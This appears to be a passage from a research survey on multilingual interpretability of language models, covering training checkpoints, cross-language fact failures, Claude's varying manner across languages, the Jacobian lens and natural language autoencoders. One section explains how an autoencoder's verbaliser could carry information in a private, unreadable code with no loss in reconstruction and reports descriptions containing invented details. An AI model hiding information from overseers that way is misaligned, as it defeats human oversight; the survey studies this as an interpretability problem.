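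At step 1,000, these neurons were concentrated in the first layer, and languages shared few of them. By step 400,000, two languages shared about a sixth of them on average, mostly in layers 10 to 17. The model has roughly 100,000 neurons of this kind, so two random sets of 500 would share only two or three.

The researchers also took the 500 "earthquake" neurons they had found with Spanish text, set them to their typical values for that concept, and had the model generate text without a prompt. The model wrote mainly in Spanish at step 10,000 (about 5 billion tokens), but by step 400,000 (about 210 billion) it wrote about earthquakes in English. Apparently the neurons still represented the concept but no longer the language, so the model defaulted to its most common language. Using neurons found with Swahili text never made the model write in Swahili, so this evidence for an early language-specific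 stage comes from languages with more training text.

Comparing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from different checkpoints would be difficult, because each has its own dictionary. A crosscoder solves this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* feeds the same text to each checkpoint $c$ and computes a single set of feature activities from all their hidden states $h_c$. It then reconstructs each state with its own directions $d_i^c$:

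$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}h_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Bigr), \qquad \hat h_c = b^c + \sum_i z_i\,d_i^c$$

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_c \lVert h_c - \hat h_c\rVert^2 + \sum_c\sum_i z_i\,\lVert d_i^c\rVert$$

The right-hand term makes long directions costly, so a feature that does not help to reconstruct a checkpoint gets a direction near zero there. To find out when a feature matters for a task, the researchers estimate how much removing it would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form at each checkpoint. They then divide the size of each effect by the total:

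$$r_i^c = \frac{|E_i^c|}{\sum_{c'}|E_i^{c'}|}$$

In BLOOM-1B, a feature for main verbs in English had an importance score of 0.78 after 6 billion training tokens, 0.14 after 55 billion and 0.07 after 341 billion, so it mattered mostly early in training. A feature for relative pronouns, such as English "that" and Spanish "que", scored 0.35, 0.32 and 0.32 at the same points. For number agreement, the overlap between the ten most important features of English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly by 55 billion tokens and was clearly higher at 341 billion. Arabic and Hindi shared fewer features with the others, and much of Hindi's overlap came from punctuation.

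These scores show that some features lose importance while others keep or gain it. They are only indirect evidence that single-language features merge into shared ones, because they do not show whether one feature turns into another. The crosscoder also computes a feature's activity from all three checkpoints together, so a feature that responds to five languages may respond to some of them only because of the later checkpoints, even if it already mattered at 6 billion tokens.

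### Copying before translating

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, found much less evidence of a language-specific stage. They took the concept patching that Dumas and colleagues had used on finished models and applied it to 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B. They averaged a noun's states across up to 42 translation directions, none involving English, and inserted the average into a prompt for translating a different noun between a different pair of languages. As a control, they inserted states from a prompt that copies an English word. If concepts were at first tied to English, the control should have worked much better than the average. It worked slightly better early in training when the output was English, but no better when the output was Chinese or Russian.

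Native speakers checked the answers and found that most of the wrong ones were partly right, such as "dress" instead of "skirt". Some score improvements did not reflect better translation. For example, French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. The unpatched model answered "avocado" where the dataset listed "attorney", and patching corrected this, probably because the other languages use different words for the two meanings.

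In the last tenth of training, EuroLLM's developers replaced translations mainly to and from English with texts aligned across many languages. Translation then improved, especially for languages with less training text, such as Estonian and Finnish. But the developers also raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34%, so the aligned texts may not have caused the improvement.

The checkpoints in *Copy First, Translate Later* are much closer together. Körner, Matveev and colleagues trained a nine-language model for the study, with 200 checkpoints, one every 185 million tokens. By 9.5 billion tokens, the model could repeat a given word 94% of the time and passed over 90% of the agreement tests in each of six European languages. But when asked to translate, it often copied. For example, when asked to translate the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) into French, it wrote "irréparable", reusing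 the first token and continuing in French with the wrong meaning.

At about 11 billion tokens, the model translated its first words that shared no tokens with the original, and copying errors began to decline. To find out which layers had changed, the researchers combined the final model's bottom and top layers with the middle layers of earlier checkpoints, without further training. With middle layers from 18.8 billion tokens, this hybrid reached 90% of the final model's translation accuracy, and with those from 25 billion it reached 98%. The middle layers could therefore support near-final accuracy well before the whole model reached it. They may have been able to do so even earlier, because a hybrid can also fail if its layers are incompatible.

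### A timeline and its disagreements

The table lists the main findings in order. The models differ in size, languages and data, so only dates for the same model are directly comparable.

| Tokens seen | Model | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 billion | von Rad and colleagues' two-language models | Better vocabulary already improves alignment |
| 5 billion | BLOOM-560M | Neurons found with Spanish text produce Spanish |
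| 10 billion | English-Finnish models | Correlation between translations rises in middle layers |
| 11 billion | Nine-language model | First translations without shared tokens |
| 19 billion | Nine-language model | Middle layers support 90% of final translation accuracy |
| Up to 42 billion | English-Finnish models | Added translations help on one test |
| 55 billion | BLOOM-1B | Overlap of agreement features dips |
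| 210 billion | BLOOM-560M | Neurons found with Spanish text produce English |
| 341 billion | BLOOM-1B | Overlap of agreement features is highest |
| 3.6 to 4 trillion | EuroLLM-1.7B | Translation improves for languages with less text |

The BLOOM studies describe a shift from language-specific to shared units, while *When Meanings Meet* finds shared concepts from the start. The spacing of the checkpoints could explain the difference. EuroLLM's 26 checkpoints cover 4 trillion tokens, or one every 150 billion or so on average, so a stage that ended within the first 20 billion would probably not show up. The studies also measure different things. Patching can succeed once languages share enough of a concept for translation, while the number of shared neurons may keep growing long afterwards.

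Researchers disagree more seriously about what to count. Leino and Tiedemann counted neurons whose activity indicates whether a text is English or Finnish. In all four models, the number fell quickly at first, then rose until the end of training, even though the finished models clearly shared representations across the two languages. Leino and Tiedemann therefore doubt that this number measures alignment.

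Riemenschneider and Frank's results support this doubt. Late in training, probes became worse at identifying the language from BLOOM's early and middle layers but still identified it very well from the last layers, where the model has to choose words in one language. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) found that the neurons that move a state from the shared space towards one language for output are strongly language-specific. A model that shares more concepts could need more of these neurons. Counts of language-associated units, including those selected by LAPE, are therefore better evidence of how a model handles its input and output languages than of how much meaning it shares across languages.

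### What a training history adds

The finished nine-language model still contains parameters in its first three layers that promote copying of the source word. Doubling them almost tripled the rate of copying, while halving them reduced copying and lowered translation accuracy by less than four percentage points. The checkpoints show that these parameters belong to an earlier strategy, which the model learned to restrict and which still gives the right answer when two languages share a word. Someone who saw only the finished model might mistake the parameters for a fault in its translation mechanism.

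Checkpoints can also separate explanations that fit the same final result. Leino and Tiedemann's four models ended with similar alignment, so researchers could not have learned from the finished models alone whether translations had sped up alignment. But the order of events does not establish a cause. Translation without shared tokens appeared as copying errors began to fall, and either change could have helped the other, or a third could have led to both. To test for a cause, researchers have to change the training data or the model's parts, as in the experiments with separate layers and layer swapping. They would also have to repeat the training, because most of these training histories come from a single run of each model.

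## Explaining why a model behaves differently in different languages

Llama 2 7B correctly gives Ottawa as the capital of Canada when asked in English, but gives 多伦多 (Toronto) when asked in Chinese. A good account of the model's internal states should explain differences like this and ideally predict where else they will occur. Researchers have made more progress in explaining why a model fails to recall facts in some languages than in explaining differences in manner, such as Claude's tendency to be warmer in Hindi than in Russian.

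### Three ways to miss a fact

If languages share a meaning space, a fact that the model knows in English can get lost at three points when the question is in Chinese:

- **Comprehension:** the model does not turn the Chinese question into the representation it builds for the English one, for example because it fails to connect 加拿大 with Canada.
- **Retrieval:** the model represents the question correctly but does not recall Ottawa.
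- **Expression:** the model recalls Ottawa but does not write 渥太华, the city's Chinese name.

The Canadian example comes from *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 2,619 facts in 17 languages and tested Llama 2 7B and BLOOM-560M on the languages each model supports. They scored whole answers because a wrong answer can begin with the correct token. For example, when they asked BLOOM in Chinese which continent Vinson Massif is on, it answered 南美洲 (South America), which begins with the same token as the correct 南极洲 (Antarctica).

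The facts Llama 2 got right in English and in Spanish overlapped by 89%, compared with 62% for English and Chinese. Chinese overlapped more with Japanese (71%) than with English.

### One question through the layers

Wang and colleagues compared hidden states at the last token of paired questions in two languages to find out what happens in each layer. Some pairs were the same question in both languages. Others were questions about the capitals of two different countries, or about different things, such as a capital and an official language.

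In Llama 2, the states for unrelated questions became less similar at about layer 9, so from there the state reflects what kind of fact the question asks for. The states for questions about different capitals began to diverge at layer 12, as they became specific to the answer. The states for the same question in two languages stayed similar until about layer 28, where the model shifts to the output language.

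For the Chinese question about Canada, the logit lens shows "Ottawa" in the middle layers, but the final answer is 多伦多 (Toronto). The lens shows only that "Ottawa" is decodable. This looks like an expression failure, but the model could also have a separate association in Chinese between Canada and its largest city that determines the final answer.

Changing the hidden states would help to separate the possibilities. These are the changes that should identify each failure:

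| Failure | Sign in the hidden states | Change that should produce 渥太华 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | The state at 加拿大 does not resemble the state at "Canada" | Copy the English state at the country's name into an early layer |
| Retrieval | The names match, but "Ottawa" does not rise between layers 12 and 28 | Copy the English state at the last token into a middle layer; copying the name's state does not help |
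| Expression | "Ottawa" ranks high until about layer 28, then 多伦多 overtakes it | Change how the last layers turn the answer into Chinese; copying earlier English states does not help |

The state at the country's name has to be copied first, because by the middle layers the English state at the last token already contains the answer, so copying that state would repair a comprehension failure too. A useful control is to copy the state for "Spain", which should make the model answer "Madrid" in Chinese.

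Wang and colleagues tested only the expression stage. They replaced the last layers of Llama 2 with a linear function of the hidden state at layer 30:

$$f(h_{30}) = Wh_{30} + b$$

They fitted one function per language, using 25 questions of each type that the model already answered correctly. With this shortcut, the model gave the right Chinese answer for Canada. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2. A similar shortcut raised it from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM.

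The researchers call the switch to the output language the main point of failure, but the shortcut removed only about 15% of each model's errors. Some of the remaining errors may be expression failures that a linear function cannot repair, and others may occur because the model does not know the fact in any language.

### How often each failure occurs

*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes a much larger share of errors to the earlier stages. The study tested Llama 3.2 3B on 477 facts in six languages, and the model answered 21.3% of the questions correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer appeared around layer 21, but the model failed to convert it into the target language. In the other 78.3%, the English answer never reached the top of the lens's ranking, which suggests that comprehension or retrieval failed.

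Wang and colleagues studied errors only on questions that the model answers correctly in English, whereas Lu and colleagues counted all wrong answers, so their 78.3% may include errors on facts that the model never learned. Wang and colleagues also averaged the ranks of the answers over many questions, so their results cannot show how many individual errors follow the average pattern.

Lu and colleagues then tried to repair each kind of failure. When they asked the model outright to translate the answers, it got 56.1% right, so it often had the ability to express an answer that it missed. They took the average difference between hidden states for translation prompts and for factual questions,

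$$\Delta = \bar h_{\text{translation}} - \bar h_{\text{recall}}$$

and added it at the last token in layer 21. Where the model had found the correct English answer, the share of correct final answers rose from 39.6% to 67.7%.

To study retrieval, the researchers used prompts such as "The official religion in Thailand is". In a successful run, the lens first shows "religion" at the last token and then "Buddhism". The first step occurred at layer 16 in 43.3% of English prompts but only 32.7% of prompts in other languages. The researchers averaged hidden states from prompts with five worked examples and added the average to layer 3 of ordinary prompts, and the correct English answer then appeared more often. Both changes together raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average, and by 37.6 points in the language with the lowest score.

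These gains show that the model had knowledge it was not using. They are weaker evidence of what had gone wrong, because the average from worked examples may simply clarify what kind of answer the prompt calls for. Putting the five examples in the prompt worked even better.

A model can also fail at expression in a simpler way, by giving the right answer in English instead of the language of the question. *PolyFact* (2026) examined this error in OLMo 2 after fine-tuning on factual questions with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The fine-tuning caused nearly as many of these errors as it fixed, and it made the problem worse for proper nouns, whose English forms are common in many languages.

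### Whether alignment with English predicts success

If comprehension failures are common, a model should do better on questions that it represents similarly to their English versions. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) reports that models rarely answer consistently across languages when they fail to align the name in the question across those languages. Tokenisation may contribute, since Harrasse and colleagues found that Arabic words split into many tokens reach the shared features later.

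Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can you map it to English?*, tested the link question by question in Llama 3.1 8B, using multiple-choice tests of reading, story endings and everyday reasoning. One of their scores compares the English and French versions of a question. For example, a story that begins "I am a cat" could end with "Meow!" or "Woof!". The question counts as aligned if the English story with each ending is closer to its own French translation than to the French story with the other ending.

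The researchers compared questions that the model answered correctly in both languages with questions that it answered correctly only in English. Alignment was higher for the first group in 30 of 33 comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only eight. The comparisons also overlap, because they apply three related scores to the same 11 combinations of language and test. Alignment is therefore associated with correct answers, but it is weak evidence of whether the model will answer a particular question correctly.

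Patching had a clearer effect. The researchers took 148 reading questions that the model got wrong only in Italian, and replaced the hidden state at the second-to-last token with the one from the English version. Doing this at layer 14 corrected 68.9% of the answers. Using a state from an unrelated English question with the same answer letter corrected 41.2 percentage points fewer, so much of the effect depended on the content of the question.

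This still does not isolate comprehension, because the English state may already contain the content of the chosen answer by layer 14. The patch could therefore supply the answer as well as a better representation of the question. The reading test also provides the passage that contains the answer, so it involves little recall of facts.

### Facts learned separately in each language

A model may also fail to recall a fact in one language because it learned the fact only in another. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued training a 572-million-parameter English model on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They prepared several versions of the Persian text, one of which left out every sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 test facts, such as Albert Einstein. If a model trained on that version still gave Einstein's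 place of death correctly in Persian, it must have transferred the fact from English.

Most facts the model learned in English did not transfer. Facts about Persian people and places, which are much rarer in the English text, hardly transferred at all. Deleting only the sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer was not enough to remove the fact from the Persian text.

The choice of wrong answers also mattered. Transfer looked substantially better when they were random, because a model can guess that someone with a Persian name was born in an Iranian city. The stricter test included several Iranian cities among the options.

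A model that knows a fact in two languages may therefore have learned it twice. An English answer in the middle layers does not rule this out, because a fact learned from Persian text could also pass through a representation that the lens labels in English. However, removing every mention of a subject stops the model from learning the subject's Persian name, so part of the loss may come from failing to recognise the name. The model is also small and learned Persian only after English, so transfer could be better in larger models that learn both languages together.

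### Predicting which facts will fail

Repairs apply to errors that researchers already know about. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead took facts that a model got right in English and predicted which ones it would get wrong in another language, without running the translated questions. They hypothesised that a fact and a language interfere when the model represents them in similar directions.

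For each fact, they took the hidden state $a$ of the English question, after subtracting an average to remove the effect of the prompt format. For each language, they collected hidden states from 1,200 passages and found $k$ directions $b_1, \dots, b_k$, at right angles to each other, that capture most of the variation. In this case, their interference score reduces to

$$\mathrm{CI} = \frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{j=1}^{k}|\cos(a, b_j)|$$

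Suppose a language has the two directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A fact at (0, 0, 1) has a score of 0, and one at (0, 0.6, 0.8) has a score of 0.6/3, or 0.2. The second fact should be more likely to fail in that language.

In Llama 3.2 3B, ranking facts by this score identified errors better than chance in every language tested. It also worked in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, except for Chinese in Qwen. The researchers suggest that Qwen, which saw a lot of Chinese in training, may represent some facts directly in Chinese. The rankings compare facts within one language, so the score can't only be separating languages with more training text from those with less.

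This is a prediction about unseen questions, although the researchers used a tenth of the data to choose the layer. It does not show that interference causes the errors, because a fact's frequency in the training text might affect both the angle and the accuracy. The researchers could count frequencies only for small models they trained on artificial commands. A causal test would reduce the overlap between a fact and a language and check whether the model then answers correctly.

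### Warmth in Hindi and rigour in Russian

A difference in manner, unlike a missing fact, can't be checked against a correct answer. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) measured such differences in 309,815 conversations where users asked for something subjective. The sample included about 5,000 conversations for each combination of three Claude models and 20 languages.

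A Claude model marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, appeared in each conversation. The researchers then summarised the values that tend to occur together in four scales: deference to caution, warmth to rigour, depth to brevity, and candour to execution (giving a polished, confident result). They adjusted for the task, topic and values the user expressed.

Claude's replies were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and most rigorous in English and Russian. They were most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Someone who asks in Hindi for feedback on a business plan might therefore get a more encouraging impression than someone who asks in Russian.

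The four scales capture only 15% of the variation in values between conversations, and language accounts for part of that. For comparison, the average differences between Claude models were small. Sonnet 4.6 was 0.17 standard deviations warmer than average. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 57% of its conversations were warmer than average.

The measurement could itself depend on language. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, assigned the labels. It might, for instance, mislabel ordinary politeness in Hindi as warmth. Anthropic checked the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but could not rule out some remaining bias. Anthropic also does not know what in the training data causes the differences, or how many of them are desirable.

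### The assistant's direction in 31 languages

The internal evidence comes from a different model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) studied how the model represents its role as an assistant. They translated 50 questions and 30 role descriptions, such as "hacker" or "shaman", into 30 languages.

 For each language $\ell$, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state during role-play from the average state when the model answered as itself:

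$$a_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{\text{default}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{role}}$$

The cosine similarity between this direction and the English one ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. Random variation between runs explains little of Swahili's low similarity to English. Two English runs had a similarity of 0.969, and two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. Correcting for this noise raises the Swahili figure only to about 0.41. But nobody checked the translations by hand, and repeating a run would not reveal a systematic translation error.

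Languages with more text on the web had directions closer to the English one (correlation 0.77). Tokenisation may be part of the reason, because languages that the tokeniser splits into more pieces had directions less similar to the English one (correlation −0.88). Each factor still predicted similarity when both were considered together. Chinese was an exception, with a similarity of only 0.62 despite its large share of the web. The link with web text also appeared in Gemma 2 27B and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B.

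Yoo and colleagues found that moving hidden states along these directions changes how often Qwen assists with harmful requests, so the directions affect behaviour. But they did not measure warmth or rigour, and Anthropic did not examine Claude's hidden states. So nobody has shown that differences in the assistant's direction cause Claude's manner to vary between languages, or used those differences to predict its manner in a new language.

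The amount of training text could contribute to both, but it cannot easily explain all of Anthropic's results. Claude leaned most towards candour in Dutch and most towards execution in Indonesian, although Yoo and colleagues class both languages as having plenty of web text.

A direct test would use one model for both measurements. Researchers could give it the same requests in Hindi and Russian, find a direction in its internal states that separates warm replies from rigorous ones, and shift the Hindi states along that direction to the Russian average. If the internal difference is the cause, the Hindi replies should become more rigorous while staying fluent and on topic. The direction should also predict how warm the model's replies are in other languages.

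## Putting internal states into words, and whether the words are right

Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 turn a hidden state into words, one as a ranked list of tokens and the other as a written description. Researchers can use them without first guessing what the state represents. By contrast, to look for a direction that separates warm replies from rigorous ones, they must already suspect that warmth matters.

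### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens shows which tokens a hidden state would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaces those layers with their average effect. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which give the change in each number of one vector when a number in another vector changes slightly. In a model with $L$ layers, the lens for layer $\ell$ uses the average

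$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, over every position $t$ in them, and over every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. The last step is the same as in the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

If $J_\ell$ left every vector unchanged, the two lenses would be identical. Because the average includes later positions, the Jacobian lens lists tokens that a hidden state tends to make more likely now or later in the text. It requires no labels or training. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it revealed the unstated steps of a calculation or a chain of facts more often than the logit lens and the tuned lens did, even when the researchers averaged over only ten texts.

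For example, the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" produces the reading "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this step, the researchers exchanged "spider" for "ant". Each token has its own direction at each layer, so they put the two directions side by side in a matrix $V$ and calculated how much of each the hidden state contains, $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. They then swapped the two amounts:

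$$h' = h + V\bigl(\mathrm{swap}(c) - c\bigr)$$

If $c$ is (3, 0), the edit changes it to (0, 3) and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

### What the average leaves out

A slope averaged over many texts may not describe any of them well. Suppose one direction raises a token's score by 2 in every text, while another raises it by 4 in half of the texts and lowers it by 4 in the other half. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens misses the second direction, even though it has the larger effect in every text.

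Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, express this as a product. For a direction $v$ of length 1,

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

where $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. They measure how similar the effect stays from one later position to the next ($\rho_\tau$) and from one text to another ($\rho_c$). In the example, the product is 2 × 1 × 1 for the first direction and 4 × 1 × 0 for the second. A small transformer trained on artificial sequences behaved as the theory predicts.

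According to Ostrow and colleagues, a document's topic has a steady effect across positions, while word type does not. The lens should therefore also show a text's language well, but its grammar badly. In Anthropic's experiments, which fit this prediction, past-tense sentences moved a tense probe by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. In another test, "past" appeared while the model read a passage only if the prompt had asked when the events took place. A word's absence from the top of the ranking is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information. Even the 25 or so strongest token directions together account for less than a tenth of the variation in hidden states.

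In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's readings are mostly noise. The researchers do not know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether the average slope is a poor guide so far from the output. Either way, the lens is little help in studying how a model rebuilds words from their pieces, since much of that happens in the same layers.

### What the vocabulary lets the lens show

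The lens has one direction per vocabulary entry, so it can only identify concepts that have their own token. When a model's intermediate step is "photosynthesis", the best reading is the fragment "phot". "Blackmail" appears as "black", which a reader could easily mistake for the colour.

The researchers also tried a variant, the "template lens", that can handle longer words. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that lead up to the word without using it. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the ends of these passages, subtracted the average for all the other words, and rescaled the result to allow for directions in which hidden states vary a lot anyway. The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, whereas the Jacobian lens got much worse as words got longer. But people have to choose the word list beforehand, and the template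 lens sometimes skips the intermediate step and shows the final answer, as the tuned lens does.

The single-token limit should matter most for languages whose words the tokeniser splits into many pieces. A concept could be as active when a model reads Khmer as when it reads English, but have no single Khmer token that expresses it. An English readout may then reflect only the tokeniser's vocabulary.

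The opposite happens in Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. When researchers outside Anthropic applied the lens to this model, many of the most informative readings of English text were Chinese. For example, 什么意思 ("what does it mean") appeared when it was unclear what kind of text the model was reading, such as after the first line of a poem given without introduction. Readings like "poem" and "song" followed. When the researchers pushed the hidden states away from the directions of this phrase and three similar ones, the model answered a pun about boiled eggs with facts about nutrition. Pushing the hidden states away from a random token's direction had little effect.

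An English vocabulary has no single token for "what does it mean", so a model that uses one could be in the same state without the lens showing it. Chinese tokens in the lens output are also poor evidence that Qwen processes English text in Chinese, because Chinese may just be the language whose name for the concept is short enough to be a single token. An automated search for more tokens of this kind found fewer than the researchers had hoped, and they suspect that most such concepts have no single token in any language.

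### One label, several tasks

The lens tests an English reading better than the logit lens could, because researchers can swap the directions it finds. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of 小 (small), the lens showed "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, along with the Chinese answer 大. Replacing the two English directions with the ones for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长, Chinese for "long". The model therefore uses directions with English labels to produce a Chinese word. These directions could still represent concepts shared by both languages, with English words as the closest labels.

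Another experiment shows how much a label's meaning depends on the task. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

| Task | Normal answer | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
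| Say whether the passage switches language, when it contains a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the readings about equally often in all the tasks. It could be decoded every time, but the model used it only to answer questions about the language. Something else in the hidden states must keep the model writing in Spanish. Editing the representation labelled "Spanish" in the lens would not change the output language, even though the label is accurate.

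The lens can label parts of a model as well as hidden states. One example is a transcoder feature, which reads one direction and writes another. The lens matched the direction it reads to "water" in several languages and to common French words such as "avec" and "une", and the direction it writes to "eau" and fragments that begin with "ea". The feature seems to combine a shared concept with a signal for French to produce the French word, but this interpretation is based on the feature's weights and has yet to be tested by editing.

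### Tests from outside Anthropic

A reviewer invited by Anthropic considered the method good for suggesting hypotheses but less good for confirming them, and expected it to miss some things and give some false readings. The reviewer also had doubts about the multilingual results, since English tokens may rank higher because their output vectors are longer, whatever the model represents. The reviewer's team nevertheless reproduced several of the main experiments on Qwen.

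An attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage on GPT-2 failed. In GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers, and in GPT-2 medium at 22 of 23. These rankings are weak evidence against the method, because in Claude, too, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, although it was the best at finding intermediate steps. GPT-2 is also one of the models on which the logit lens works well.

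But the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the next five tokens, a task that should suit a method that averages over later positions. In the larger GPT-2, this gap was smaller, but it was wider for later tokens than for the first one. Both GPT-2 models are tiny by current standards, with at most 355 million parameters, so the lens may work only in larger models. A fairer test would look for intermediate steps, which the replication did not do.

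### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the limits of a fixed vocabulary by training two copies of a language model to work as a pair. The first, the verbaliser, receives a hidden state in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original hidden state. With $V$ for the verbaliser, $R$ for the reconstructor and $z$ for the description, training minimises

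$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(h)}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average state $\bar h$ and 1 if it is always exactly right.

The reconstructor learns by gradient descent on its reconstruction error. Gradients can't pass through the verbaliser's choice of words, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same state, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. Before this joint training, both copies learn from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which describe what a model might consider when predicting the next word of a text. This first stage alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raises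 it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The loss does not require a description to be true, or even readable. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "banana" for every plural noun and the reconstructor learned to treat "banana" as a sign of the plural. The reconstruction would be as good as with the word "plural". In general, if $s$ is any reversible code for texts, the verbaliser can write $s(z)$ instead of $z$ and the reconstructor can decode it first:

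$$\lVert h - R(s^{-1}(s(z)))\rVert^2 = \lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

The plain description and the coded one have exactly the same loss. The starting point and a penalty for drifting away from it favour plain language. Without the initial summaries, some early runs ended up producing garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving.

The finished verbalisers show little sign of a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information must lie in the descriptions' meaning rather than their exact English wording.

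Invented details are a bigger problem. According to one description, a text about Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of royal annals, but it did not. Such errors can even help reconstruction. Deleting false claims that were related to the text hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, presumably because the wrong Korean source still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. Deleting true claims hurt most, but the differences were too noisy to show which individual claims were false. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same.

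Broad claims about a text's theme were right more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. People can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have nothing to check claims about what the model is planning or assuming against. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it could infer something from a hidden state that the original model never inferred.

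Researchers can test such claims by editing the description. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit and carrots. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, reconstructed a hidden state from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own state. The model changed its rhyme as intended in about half the attempts. A successful edit shows that the edited part of the description concerns something the model uses, but the rest may still be wrong.

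### The model that answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, a user wrote in English about being unable to sleep and drinking vodka at three in the morning, and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions of its hidden states mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

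They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before it began, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. A model trained on such examples would learn to guess the prompt's original language from small oddities in the English. The researchers searched the training data and found examples of this kind.

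In the Russian conversation, an AI investigator limited to the Jacobian lens's top 25 tokens at a single layer found nothing specific to Russian before "vodka". Its answer counted as wrong because the benchmark took the correct answers from the autoencoder's descriptions. The lens may have missed the information, since it covers only a small part of a hidden state. But the verbaliser may also have turned a faint trace of translated English into a confident statement about the user.

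The evidence doesn't settle which is right. The champagne test shows that the model didn't need "vodka" to switch, but later words could have triggered the switch. The faulty examples fit a model that represents either that the user is Russian or only that the reply will be in Russian, since both lead to the same reply.

An experiment like the one with the Spanish passage could tell them apart. Researchers could replace the supposed Russian content of the early hidden states with Korean content. If that content concerns the user, the replacement should also change other things that depend on where the user lives, such as which country's helpline the model suggests. If it concerns only the reply, only the reply's language should change. If the reply stays in Russian, the early states probably did not determine its language.

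### Different dictionaries for the same hidden states

Comparing the two accounts assumes that one of them could be correct. Since nobody specified the model's internal structure, there may be several equally good descriptions of it.

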